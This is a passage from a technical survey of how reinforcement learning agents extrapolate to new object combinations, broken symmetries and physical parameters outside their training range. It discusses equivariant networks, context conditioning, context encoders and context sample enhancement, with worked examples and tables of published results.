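*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves that data from varied scenes, however much there is, doesn't determine how objects behave in a new combination. In the paper's models, all objects of a type follow the same rule, such as one braking rule for all cars, and the rule can depend on related objects, such as the signals that control a car and the pedestrians in its path. For any such model, any set of observed scene layouts and any new layout, there is another such model that gives exactly the same probabilities in every observed layout but different ones in the new layout. This holds even if the learner knows all the objects and how they are related.

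Their example has two braking rules. The first makes a car brake if any of its signals tells pedestrians to walk, and the second if an odd number of them do. Under either rule, a car also brakes if a pedestrian is crossing in front of it, and 20% of the time an inattentive driver does the opposite of what the rule requires. The two rules are indistinguishable as long as no car has more than one signal. But if a car has two signals, both say "walk" and nobody is crossing, it brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Sharing one rule across all cars doesn't help distinguish them, because either rule can be shared. The three braking rules for friction and gravity present the same problem, with physical values in place of the number of signals.

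Ejaz and Bareinboim also prove conditions under which transfer is possible. The learner must know which kinds of objects influence which. It can then predict what a car in a new scene will do if some car in a familiar scene had related objects covering the same range of possibilities, and if neither car shares a hidden cause with anything else in its scene. A new junction may have any number of cars, provided each one's immediate surroundings match a case from training. For a car with two signals, the learner needs either a training scene that contains such a car or a further assumption, for example that the car responds only to whether any signal shows "walk".

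Results from simulated traffic scenes agreed with the theory. Ejaz and Bareinboim trained networks with shared rules on 10,000 samples per scene and used them to estimate how likely a car was to brake if someone made all the pedestrians in its path cross. When the training scenes determined the answer according to the theory, their networks' error was often about one hundredth that of the simpler alternatives. Networks trained only on a scene with at most one signal per car did poorly on a car with two signals, but adding a second training scene restored their accuracy.

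For the warehouse, this suggests counting each box's neighbours as well as the total number of boxes. When twelve boxes are spread over a large floor, each may have surroundings that the robot already encountered with five boxes. But a rule fitted to isolated boxes has not been fitted to any data on boxes in a heap. The theorem also applies only to predicting what objects will do, and the pool example shows that a good plan can depend on distant objects even when those predictions don't.

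### Finding the objects in an image

An object-centric agent that receives camera images must first divide them into objects. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes slot attention as a central component of many methods that do this without labelled examples. Slot attention uses a set of "slots", each a list of numbers meant to describe one object. The slots compete for regions of the image over several rounds, and each slot is updated from the regions assigned to it. The system is typically trained to reconstruct the image, or features of it, from the slots. Versions for video also predict movement or depth, which helps them follow an object from one frame to the next.

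A system can reconstruct an image well without separating its objects correctly. One slot may combine a box with its shadow, or two slots may split a large box between them, and the reconstruction will look just as good. If the system has seven slots and the floor has twelve boxes, some slots must cover several boxes or some boxes will be missing. Errors also become more likely as the number of boxes grows. If the system separates each box correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five boxes right in 77% of images and all twelve in 54%. The policy may then fail with twelve boxes even if its rule for handling boxes is perfect.

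*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning: From Pixels to Policies, and Where It Breaks* (2025) studies the whole process from images to control, using a task called Generalization Arena built from combinations of shapes and colours. In a simulator, an engineer can find the source of a failure by giving the policy the true list of objects instead of the slots. If the robot can then handle twelve boxes, the fault lies in how the system divides the image, and changing the relational network won't fix it.

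## Symmetry assumptions and their cost when the symmetry fails

A network that treats boxes as a set relies on a symmetry, because reordering the list of boxes doesn't change the correct action. Many control problems also have geometric symmetries. If a robot can reach a box on its right, the mirrored movement should reach a box on its left. An agent with this symmetry built in can learn to reach left by training only on the right, provided that the robot and its surroundings really are symmetric. If they aren't, an engineer can often calculate how much the assumption reduces performance, which is unusual for an inductive bias.

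### What a symmetry requires

Let g stand for a transformation, such as a reflection or a quarter turn, and write gs and ga for the transformed state and action. A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged. It is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. Write Q(s, a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A symmetric problem calls for an invariant Q and an equivariant policy:

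- Q(gs, ga) = Q(s, a)
- π(gs) = gπ(s)

This is justified if the rewards and the transitions are themselves symmetric:

- R(gs, ga) = R(s, a)
- T(gs′ | gs, ga) = T(s′ | s, a)

Under these conditions, every plan that starts from s has a transformed copy that starts from gs and earns the same rewards with the same probabilities. Transforming the best action in s therefore gives the best action in gs. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) gives this result for discrete time, and *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control* (2025) proves a version for continuous time.

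CartPole is a simple example. Its state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each. Reflecting the scene reverses all four signs and swaps the actions "push left" and "push right". If the agent should push right when the pole leans 3 degrees to the right, it should push left in the mirrored state. An agent with this symmetry built in only has to learn half of the state space. In a task with symmetry under quarter turns, it would only have to learn a quarter.

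The exceptions are states that are their own mirror image, such as a motionless, upright pole on a cart at the centre of the track. Abreu, Reis and Lau (2023), in *Addressing imperfect symmetry*, call these neutral states and give the example of a humanoid robot standing with its feet together. If a symmetric policy lifts the left foot in one state, it must lift the right foot in the mirrored state. Here the two states are the same, so the policy can't lift either foot first, and the robot could only jump with both feet. A policy can avoid this by choosing a foot at random, or the engineer can drop the symmetry near such states, as Abreu and colleagues do.

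### Building the constraint into a network

This approach is based on the MDP homomorphism, which maps an MDP to a smaller one by merging equivalent state-action pairs while preserving their rewards and transitions. An optimal policy for the smaller MDP translates back into an optimal policy for the original. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) used this idea to design neural networks. The engineer has to supply the symmetry, since finding all the symmetries of an MDP is computationally hard even when its rewards and transitions are fully known.

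Their method starts with an ordinary layer of weights W and averages it over the transformations:

S(W) = average over all g of (K_g⁻¹ × W × L_g)

Here L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g transforms its output. The formula transforms the input, applies the weights, undoes the transformation on the output and averages the results.

Suppose a single layer scores CartPole's two actions using only the pole's angle θ, with −1 × θ for "push left" and 3 × θ for "push right". Flipping the sign of θ and swapping the two scores gives −3 × θ for left and 1 × θ for right. Averaging these with the original scores gives −2 × θ for left and 2 × θ for right, which swap when θ changes sign. With all four inputs, a layer like this has eight weights, but only four are free, because each weight for "right" must be the negative of the matching weight for "left". A stack of such layers is also equivariant.

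These networks learned faster than standard ones in CartPole, a grid world and the video game Pong. In Pong they also learned faster than networks that used data augmentation. Their advantage was much smaller in Breakout, another video game. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Walters and Platt, 2022) applied the approach to rotations in robot manipulation and reported that its agents could learn from significantly less experience than competing algorithms. In such tasks, only part of the action should rotate. If someone turns the table, the direction in which the robot's hand moves has to turn with it, but how far the gripper opens should stay the same.

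### The error that no amount of training removes

Dian Wang, the lead author of the rotation paper, also worked on what happens when the assumed symmetry is wrong. Wang, Park and colleagues (2022), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, distinguished three cases, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, extended the distinction to individual inputs. For a given input and transformation, the equivariance is

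- correct if the transformed input also occurs and the transformed answer is right there;
- incorrect if the transformed input occurs but needs a different answer;
- extrinsic if the transformed input never occurs.

A network's symmetry assumption can be correct, incorrect or extrinsic, depending on the input. If the network has to give a digit and its upside-down image the same label, the assumption is correct for 0, incorrect for 6, which turns into 9, and extrinsic for 4, because an upside-down 4 isn't a digit.

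Incorrect equivariance puts a floor under the error. The 2023 paper proves this for a network that must give all equivalent inputs the same label. The best it can do is choose the label that is right most often within each set of equivalent inputs, so

minimum error = total probability of the inputs whose correct label differs from that choice.

The same calculation works for a choice between actions, once the engineer has undone the transformation. Suppose a robot has to pass a box that stands slightly to the right of its path in state A and slightly to the left in state B, the mirror image of A. On an open floor, it would pass on the left in A and on the right in B, but warehouse rules require it to always pass on the left. An equivariant policy that passes on the left in A must pass on the right in B. If A makes up 40% of the robot's decisions and B makes up 30%, the best equivariant policy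 passes on the left in A and is wrong in B, so it makes the wrong choice in at least 30% of decisions. Choosing a side at random would raise this to 35%. An unconstrained network could learn to pass on the left in both states.

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of floor with a robot arm that learned from demonstrations. One task was to stack a triangle on a cube, where mirroring is correct. The other was to push a red cube to the left and a yellow triangle to the right, where mirroring is incorrect because the required directions don't change when the scene is reflected. If c is the share of stacking tasks, a mirror-equivariant policy can in theory succeed at most 0.5 + 0.5 × c of the time, or 75% for an equal mix. The policy's measured success rate closely followed this limit as c changed, while an unconstrained network's stayed fairly stable.

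When actions are numbers, the lowest possible average squared error is the variance of the correct actions within each set of equivalent states, again after undoing the transformation. Suppose a robot on a level floor has to steer 5 degrees right for one goal and 5 degrees left for the mirrored goal. A sideways slope changes these to 7 degrees right and 3 degrees left. A mirrored policy has to steer by the same amount in both cases, so its best choice is 5 degrees, which is off by 2 degrees each time and gives a squared error of 4.

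In reinforcement learning, a symmetry that fails in one place can also cause errors elsewhere, because the agent estimates the value of each state from the states that follow it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares the real environment with a symmetric one made by averaging over all the transformations. For example, in a grid with quarter-turn symmetry, a single obstacle might block a move at one of four equivalent positions. In the averaged grid, the move fails a quarter of the time at all four. An agent that learned from the averaged grid would overestimate the move's value at the obstacle and underestimate it at the other three positions.

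Let ε_R be the difference in reward between the real and averaged environments for a given state and action, and ε_P the difference in transitions, measured by total variation distance. Chang and colleagues prove that

largest error in Q ≤ (1 / (1 − γ)) × largest value of (ε_R + 2 × γ × V_max × ε_P),

where γ is the discount factor and V_max is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, a reward difference of 0.01 in a single state can change values elsewhere by at most 1. A transition difference of 0.01 gives a limit of 198, which says almost nothing because two values can never be more than 200 apart. The bound shows how a local asymmetry can affect distant states, but it is too loose to predict how much harm a small difference in dynamics will do.

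### Why a slightly wrong symmetry can still help

An equivariant policy has less to learn, and with little data this advantage can outweigh the error from a false assumption. Suppose the robot on the slope learns the two steering angles from noisy examples with a standard deviation of 6 degrees. An unconstrained learner averages the examples for each goal separately. A hard-constrained learner pools examples from both goals, which halves the effect of the noise but adds an unavoidable error of 4. A soft-constrained learner could keep half of the measured difference between the two goals. The average squared errors are as follows.

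| Examples per goal | No constraint | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 23.5 | 22 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 4.4 |

The hard constraint is best with one example, the soft constraint with five, and no constraint with 50. In all three columns, training covers both goals. If it covers only the first, the soft constraint restricts the learner as much as the hard one does, as it did for the braking force. Both learners then steer about 7 degrees to the left for the second goal instead of the correct 3.

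### A sloped floor and unequal motors

Abreu and colleagues ran a large test of approximate symmetry on a simulated four-legged robot with eight motors and eight symmetries, including the identity. The robot had to walk in eight directions without turning its body. The researchers compared plain PPO with three soft methods that add a symmetry term to PPO's loss. The mirror method penalises any difference between π(gs) and gπ(s). The proximal method also limits how far each update can move the policy. The adaptive method adjusts the assumed symmetry during training, for example by learning that a weak motor needs a larger command than its mirrored partner. The table shows each method's best average return across all test directions.

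| Condition | Plain PPO | Mirror | Proximal | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric robot, level floor | 892 | 2082 | 2157 | 2183 |
| Same, but training on two of the eight directions | 824 | 2078 | 2040 | 2580 |
| Motor strengths from 0.3 to 1.7 times normal | 918 | 1140 | 1307 | 1686 |
| Two feet heavier than normal | 449 | 1265 | 1160 | 1689 |
| Same, but training on four of the eight directions | 373 | 702 | 847 | 1157 |
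| Floor with a 5-degree slope | 764 | 1442 | 1658 | 1333 |

The soft methods beat plain PPO in every row, even with motors of very unequal strength. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the researchers tuned the symmetry methods for each condition but used the same settings for PPO throughout. PPO also did badly on the symmetric robot when it trained in all eight directions, so its low scores reflect poor learning more than poor extrapolation.

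Comparing each symmetry method with itself is a fairer test of extrapolation. On the symmetric robot, training in only two directions lowered the scores of the mirror and proximal methods by 5% or less and raised the adaptive method's score. When two of the robot's feet were heavier, training in half of the directions lowered the scores by 27% to 45%. These averages include the trained directions, so the loss in the untrained ones may have been larger. An inexact symmetry still improved learning here, but was a much less reliable basis for extrapolation.

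Of the three methods, the adaptive one did best with unequal motors and heavier feet but worst on the slope listed in the table. It assumes that a simple scaling or shift can correct the mirrored action, but walking uphill may need a different gait from walking downhill.

The robot in this experiment couldn't sense the slope. If it could, the engineer would do better to include the slope in the state and mirror it along with everything else. The symmetry would then hold again, because a robot walking across a floor that slopes down to its left is the exact mirror image of one whose floor slopes down to its right. The symmetry would link different contexts instead of states within one context, so an agent trained only on leftward slopes could handle rightward slopes of the same angle. This is extrapolation over an ordinal factor.

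### A tilted camera

Rotating the objects on a table rotates the camera's image if the camera is directly overhead, but not if it is tilted. With a tilted camera, a network that is equivariant to image rotation therefore has the wrong symmetry, but usually an extrinsic one, because the camera never produces the rotated images.

Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that such a constraint can still help. Their networks classified the rotation between two pictures of three toy ducks as one of eight angles. When the researchers distorted the pictures in several ways that made the equivariance extrinsic, the equivariant network beat an ordinary convolutional network under each distortion, especially with little data. In another version, they made the symmetry incorrect by reversing the direction of rotation in the label for some arrangements of the ducks, and the ordinary network did better. Reversal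 doesn't affect rotations of 0 or 180 degrees, but for the other six angles an equivariant network can be right only half the time, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 62.5%. The researchers also reported that extrinsic constraints improved reinforcement learning for robot manipulation.

The 2023 paper shows that extrinsic equivariance can also hurt performance. In another version of the red cube and yellow triangle task, the two sides of the table had different shades of grey, so a mirrored scene never occurred. The mirror-equivariant network could tell left from right only by learning which shades belonged to which side, while an ordinary network could use position directly. The equivariant network succeeded 71.5% of the time and the ordinary one 99.5%. Extrinsic equivariance doesn't impose a minimum error, but it can make an easy problem hard to learn.

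The theory assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In extrapolation, the agent may meet the transformed states that never occurred in training. For a robot that has only walked to the right, left-right symmetry is extrinsic during training. When the robot first has to walk to the left, the symmetry is correct if its motors match and incorrect if one is worn, and we can't tell which from good training results.

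### Hard, soft and partial constraints

When the symmetry is close to exact, hard constraints tend to do best. *Leveraging Symmetry in RL-based Legged Locomotion Control* (2024) compared them with data augmentation and plain PPO on four tasks for two-legged walking robots. Hard constraints performed best overall, but augmentation coped with slight asymmetries in the robot's dynamics. In *Phase-Based Multi-Gait Learning for a Salamander-Like Robot* (2025), augmentation raised the average reward for diagonal walking from 4.57 with ordinary training to 6.55.

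Both hard and soft constraints usually apply the same assumption everywhere, even if it fails only near one obstacle. Chang and colleagues instead let the agent use the symmetry in some places and ignore it in others:

1. Train two models to predict what happens after each action, one equivariant and one unconstrained.
2. Mark the states and actions where their predictions differ unusually strongly.
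3. Train a gate, a small network that recognises such cases.
4. Use an equivariant policy and value function where the gate finds the symmetry intact, and unconstrained ones elsewhere.

In a grid world without obstacles, this partially equivariant agent matched a strictly equivariant one. As obstacles increased, the strict agent's performance fell much faster than the other agents' did. Approximately equivariant agents, which relax the symmetry everywhere, were only slightly better than an unconstrained agent. The partially equivariant agent did best throughout.

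The results on simulated robots were less consistent than the paper claims. On a robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, the strict agent and one of the approximate ones became unstable or collapsed, while the partially equivariant agent stayed stable and did best. It was also clearly ahead on a four-legged robot. But the strict agent was slightly ahead in Swimmer, where the symmetry is almost exact, and the unconstrained agent was slightly ahead in Hopper, a one-legged robot. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes longer to train and helps little when something like gravity breaks the symmetry everywhere.

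These experiments measured how well agents learned in their training environments. The gate can detect an asymmetry only from recorded experience, so it may miss one that first appears in deployment.

### What to check before imposing a symmetry

The engineer should first write down how the transformation changes every input and action. Mistakes are easy here because a reflection may reverse some joint angles, leave others unchanged, and swap the left and right legs. She can then test the two conditions in a simulator by taking an action from many states, taking the transformed action from each transformed state, and comparing the rewards and next states. The real robot needs the same test, because the simulator may treat its eight motors as identical when they aren't.

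The test of a symmetry should cover both training and deployment conditions. A slope, a worn motor, a side wind or a one-way rule can each break a symmetry that held in training. If the agent can measure the cause, the engineer should add it to the state and transform it with the other variables. If it can't, she should estimate how often equivalent states will need different actions and calculate the minimum error that results. Halving the data needed may justify a minimum error of 1%, but it doesn't justify 30%.

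She should also look for neutral states, especially at the start of an episode, and make sure the policy can break the tie. A soft or partial constraint can handle a small or local asymmetry that training covers. If the asymmetry appears only after deployment, she needs at least a few trials on the real slope or with the worn motor.

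## Physical parameters outside the trained range

Gravity, friction, mass and motor strength are ordinal factors, so a robot can encounter values above or below the ones it trained with. Symmetry rarely helps, because a heavy load isn't the mirror image of a light one. The agent needs some other assumption about how the right action changes with the parameter. Without one, the output of the most common kind of network changes linearly outside the trained range.

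### What an ordinary network does by default

Many policies use networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, so the network computes a function made of straight pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that along any line leading away from the origin, the slope of a two-layer network's output approaches a constant, with the deviation shrinking in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof covers very wide networks trained in very small steps. In experiments with other depths and widths, the outputs became straight almost as soon as the training data ended, and a linear fit explained more than 99% of their variation.

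Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs v²/10 metres to stop from speed v. An agent trains at speeds up to 20 m/s and learns this relation perfectly in that range. Above 20 m/s, its estimate continues in a straight line with the slope it had at 20 m/s, adding 4 metres of stopping distance for each extra metre per second.

| Speed (m/s) | True stopping distance (m) | Network's estimate (m) | Shortfall (m) |
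|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 25 | 62.5 | 60 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 40 | 160 | 120 | 40 |
| 60 | 360 | 200 | 160 |

When the agent's speed is twice as far outside the trained range, the distance it leaves for braking falls short by four times as much. The agent would appear to extrapolate well in a test at 25 m/s, but at 40 m/s it would start braking 120 metres before an obstacle and hit it at 20 m/s.

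Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks failed in this way on quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. Replacing the ReLUs helped only when the new unit resembled the function to be learned. Two-layer networks of squaring units extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

A network's default of extrapolating linearly helps when the true relation is linear and the training data are varied enough. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide two-layer network learns a linear relation everywhere if its training data cover every direction from the origin. Mass and friction are never negative, so their raw values don't meet this condition, but an engineer can often fix that by subtracting typical values from the inputs and outputs. This doesn't work for the L-shaped set of friction and gravity values, because an L doesn't surround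 any point where the engineer could put the origin.

The remedy is to build the curved part of the relation into the network by hand, so that the network only has to learn a straight line. If the car's network receives v² instead of v, the stopping distance is a straight line with a slope of 0.1, and the network correctly estimates 360 metres at 60 m/s. Taking logarithms of the inputs and the output also turns any product of powers, such as v² / (2 × friction × gravity), into a linear relation. Xu and colleagues use this idea to explain why some graph networks work on larger graphs than they were trained on. In a shortest-path problem, for example, a network that pools by taking the minimum only has to learn addition.

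Using squared speed as an input fails if the brakes overheat and fade in stops from above 35 m/s. The true stopping distance then grows faster than v², and the training data would not show this.

### Telling the policy the value

Context conditioning gives the policy the value of the parameter, such as the current friction. The simplest version, concatenation, appends the value to the list of numbers that describe the state. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) tested it in *Contextualize Me* with CARL, their library of standard reinforcement learning tasks with adjustable physics.

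Even in very simple tasks, agents can do badly when physical parameters change. An agent trained to swing up a pendulum under default physics did badly under many other values of gravity and pendulum length. The difficulty sometimes changed abruptly. The task was hard when the pendulum's maximum speed was below about 0.7 times the default, and abruptly became easier above that. In CartPole, one agent trained on 64 pole lengths without being told the length, and a separate specialist trained on each length. The general agent completed around 40% fewer episodes than the specialists, although it had trained on every pole length in the test.

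Supplying the context had mixed results:

- In Walker, a two-legged simulated robot, the researchers varied the viscosity of the surroundings from 1 to 2.5 times the default. Agents that received the context learned faster, reached higher scores and failed less often in testing.
- When the length of the pendulum varied, the context made no meaningful difference to the average. It helped at some unseen lengths, and at others the agent without it was far better.
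- In CartPole with varying pole length and time between actions, agents with the context handled more of the long intervals.
- In CartPole with varying pole length and gravity, the agent without the context did much better.

Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of gravity and pole length cancel out in the last case. This makes sense because how fast a pole tips over depends on gravity divided by length, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. An agent that receives gravity and length separately has to discover this, so an engineer who knows the physics should supply the ratio. No agent in the CartPole tests reliably handled new combinations of the two parameters, let alone values outside the trained range.

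*Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) helps explain when context matters. A policy that ignores the context can do arbitrarily badly if different contexts call for opposite actions, as in Biedenkapp's two-action example, but it can still do well if the same action makes progress in every context.

The paper also proposes an alternative to concatenation called the Decision Adapter. It relies on a hypernetwork, which is a network whose outputs are the weights of another network. The policy chooses an action in three steps:

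1. The hypernetwork H receives the context c and produces the weights of a small network A, the adapter.
2. The first layers of the policy turn the state into a list of features x.
3. The adapter computes a correction from x, and the remaining layers continue with the corrected features, x + A(x; H(c)).

An adapter whose weights come from a hypernetwork might extrapolate better than a ReLU network that takes mass and acceleration together as inputs. Suppose the correct force is the robot's mass times its target acceleration, so doubling both quadruples the force. Far enough outside the trained range, the ReLU network's output grows only linearly, so the force is too small. The adapter can multiply the acceleration by a weight that the hypernetwork computes from the mass. This weight only needs to grow linearly with mass, which is how the hypernetwork extrapolates by default.

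Beukman and colleagues tested this in a task where the agent has to keep a moving point near zero and the context multiplies the effect of every action. A negative context reverses the action, so an agent that doesn't know the context can't succeed. The agents trained on contexts of −5, −1, 1 and 5 and were tested on contexts from −10 to 10. The Decision Adapter performed better than concatenation and two other ways of using the context, both overall and outside the trained range. All the designs had about the same number of weights, so its advantage did not come from a larger network.

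Another experiment tested the effect of adding irrelevant numbers to the context. In CartPole, the pole's length was the only physical parameter that changed, and the researchers added up to 100 numbers that were always 1 in training and 0 in testing. With no irrelevant numbers or just one, the Decision Adapter and concatenation both scored close to the maximum. With 20, concatenation did much worse. The Decision Adapter's score stayed fairly stable, and its score with 100 irrelevant numbers was still clearly higher than concatenation's with 20. The results were similar when the irrelevant numbers varied randomly from episode to episode, and on Ant, a four-legged robot whose mass changed.

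Concatenation probably fails because an input that always equals 1 adds a constant to every unit it feeds. Training adjusts the rest of the network to that constant, and setting the input to 0 removes it. In the Decision Adapter, the same change distorts the correction, but the features of the state still reach the later layers directly. An engineer who isn't sure which parameters matter therefore has a good reason to prefer the adapter. However, it takes longer to train, overfits if the training contexts are too similar, and loses its advantage over concatenation when the context values are noisy.

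Both methods fail if the right behaviour switches at some value of the parameter. A robot may be able to lift every load it trained with but have to drag loads above 80 kg, where its motors reach their limit. Given an 85 kg load, the policy receives a number only slightly larger than the values it was trained on, and it tries to lift the load.

### Working out the value from experience

Often nobody can measure the parameter, so the agent uses a network called an encoder to infer it from what happens after each action. There are two main ways to train the encoder. One is to train it to help predict the next state, then freeze it and train the policy. The other, used by Ndir and colleagues, is to train the encoder and the policy together, so that the encoder learns whatever helps the policy choose actions. They reason that an agent with only one attempt doesn't need to know everything about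 the dynamics.

The two methods were compared on four tasks. The scores below are for parameter values outside the trained range. A score of 0 matches an agent that acts at random, and 1 matches an agent that trained only under default physics.

| Task and parameter | Trained values | Tested values | Encoder trained with the policy | Encoder trained separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, time between actions | 0.007 to 0.057 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 1.09 | 1.01 |
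| Pendulum, length | 0.07 to 1.58 | 0.01 to 10 | −0.03 | −0.48 |
| MountainCar, engine power | −5 to 5 | −10 to 10 | −0.12 | 0.55 |
| Ant, torso mass | 25 to 75 | 1 to 100 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

A score near 1 means that training across many contexts and inferring the current one worked about as well as training in a single default context. Ndir and colleagues emphasise that joint training won on three of the four tasks, but on the pendulum it scored 1.01 within the trained range and no better than chance outside it. Some of the extreme pendulum lengths may make the task impossible for any agent, which would make those scores hard to interpret.

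The same experiments also included agents that received the true value by concatenation. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, negative engine power reverses the controls. The agent given the true value earned the most reward over training, about 1,105,000, against 511,000 with joint training and 1,700 for an agent with no information about the context. On Ant, the agent given the true value earned −21,000, against 58,000 for the agent without it. The explanation by Beukman and colleagues fits the MountainCar result, since different contexts there call for opposite actions. It doesn't explain why the true value made the Ant agent worse, though Biedenkapp notes that adding the context to the state can require very different training settings.

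*Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) applies context inference to a much richer simulator, the racing game Gran Turismo. In SPARC, a single policy is trained to drive many cars and then tested in cars it never drove in training, without receiving their properties as input. On two of three tracks, SPARC was the fastest of the methods that receive no context during the test. It also completed laps in more of the unfamiliar cars than any other method across the three tracks combined.

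SPARC was compared with RMA, which trains in two phases. RMA first trains a policy that receives an encoded version of the true context, then trains a second network, the adapter, to reproduce that encoding from recent experience. The engineer has to choose one saved version from the first phase for the adapter to imitate. SPARC trains both parts in a single phase, so its adapter learns from a series of good versions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* suggests that this is why SPARC beat RMA, since an adapter fitted to one version can specialise in some cars and do worse on others. The result is encouraging for practical use, but cars differ in many properties at once, so it doesn't show how far the policy can extrapolate over any one of them.

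An encoder cannot infer a changed parameter if the early part of an episode contains no sign of the change. Suppose a car has a rear wing that rises at 200 km/h and presses the tyres onto the road. At lower speeds, it behaves exactly like a car without a wing, so no encoder could tell them apart. An encoder's estimate can also lag when a parameter changes during an episode. The encoder of Ndir and colleagues averages over all the transitions so far, so after 90 steps on pavement and 10 on grass, 90% of the transitions in the average still come from pavement.

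### Calculating what nearby contexts would be like

An engineer who knows the equations of motion can calculate how a slight change in a parameter would affect the outcome of an action. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses such calculations to train an agent for a range of contexts with data from only one.

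Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which most value-based training methods try to satisfy. It defines the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Q(s, a, c) = expected value of [R + γ × Q(s′, a′, c)]

Here a′ is the policy's next action and γ is again the discount factor. The reward R and the next state s′ both depend on the context c. The agent has data only from the training context c₀, so Chapman and colleagues replace both with straight-line approximations around c₀. If f(s, a, c) is the next state in a deterministic environment, the approximation is

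f(s, a, c) ≈ f(s, a, c₀) + (∂f/∂c) × (c − c₀),

where ∂f/∂c is the rate at which the next state changes with the context, measured at c₀. Substituting this and the matching approximation for the reward gives the context-enhanced Bellman equation.

In practice, the agent doesn't solve this equation directly. It uses a procedure called context sample enhancement, which edits recorded transitions. For each one, the procedure picks a small random change Δc and computes

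- new next state = s′ + (∂f/∂c) × Δc
- new reward = r + (∂R/∂c) × Δc + (∂R/∂s′) × (∂f/∂c) × Δc

The last term is needed because a different next state can earn a different reward. The procedure labels the edited transition with the context c₀ + Δc, and the agent trains on it as if it had happened.

Suppose a robot pushes a stationary 1 kg block hard enough to give it a speed of 1 m/s. The same push would give a block of m kilograms a speed of 1/m. At 1 kg, the speed changes with mass at a rate of −1, so the procedure extrapolates linearly and generates a speed of 2 − m.

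| Mass (kg) | True speed (m/s) | Generated speed (m/s) | Error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −1 | 1.33 |

The approximation is very accurate at 10% above the training mass, but at 3 kg the generated block moves backwards when pushed. If the engineer had used 1/m as the context instead of m, the generated speeds would all be exact, so the choice of parameter matters as much here as it did for braking distance.

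Chapman and colleagues prove a matching result for whole episodes. For a fixed policy,

largest error in Q ≤ K × (distance from c to c₀)² / (1 − γ).

K depends mainly on how sharply the dynamics and rewards curve, and it is zero if both are linear. It also grows with the size of the rewards and with how strongly the policy reacts to small changes in the state. Chapman and colleagues also show that if the error in Q is below δ for every suitably smooth policy, then any such policy within ε of the best in the approximate problem is within 2δ + 2ε of the best in the real one.

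The proof requires a low discount factor, γ. In many physical systems, a small shift in the state shifts the next state by at least as much. If the policy's action also changes by one unit for each unit of change in the state, the proof requires γ < 0.5. Reinforcement learning often uses a γ such as 0.99, but with γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for only about a thousandth of its value. The theorem explains why the error should grow with the square of the distance, but it doesn't guarantee much for long tasks.

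In an experiment on a small grid world where all the values can be calculated exactly, the error did grow with the square of the distance. On a pendulum task with varying gravity and a varying target position, context sample enhancement consistently beat ordinary training in the single context. It roughly matched an agent trained with domain randomisation in real nearby contexts, and for some targets it was much better.

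Two harder tasks used simulated animals with a variable goal. A cheetah had to run at a target speed, and for targets between 0 and 2 the enhanced agent did nearly as well as in its training context. For targets above 2.6, ordinary training did better than the enhanced agent. An ant had to walk in a given direction. The enhanced agent matched the agent trained with domain randomisation in all but one band of directions, where the enhanced agent did worse. Only the rewards changed in these two tasks, so the results don't show whether the method can extrapolate over mass or friction in a complicated robot.

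The method would fail, for example, when a robot's wheels lose grip. Suppose the robot trains on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and its wheels need only 0.4 to avoid slipping. While the wheels grip, the exact coefficient doesn't affect the robot's motion, so the rate of change of that motion with respect to friction is zero. The procedure then generates exact copies of the original transitions, labeled with other friction values. The agent learns that friction doesn't matter, so the robot skids when the coefficient drops to 0.3.

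### Predicting from differences

The methods so far all have to handle a number that was never in the training data. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) avoids this by describing each new case as a familiar case plus a familiar difference. If training covered speeds from 10 to 20 m/s, a speed of 30 can be described as an anchor of 20 plus a difference of 10. The training data includes the speed 20 and pairs of speeds that differ by 10, so only the combination is new. This turns extrapolation over a factor into something like combinatorial interpolation, which is usually easier.

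Their method, bilinear transduction, trains on pairs of examples. It learns two networks, f and g, that each produce a list of p numbers, and it predicts the answer for x from an anchor x′ as

h(x) = f(x − x′) · g(x′),

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. For a new x, it chooses an anchor from the training data such that the difference x − x′ is close to one it has already seen.

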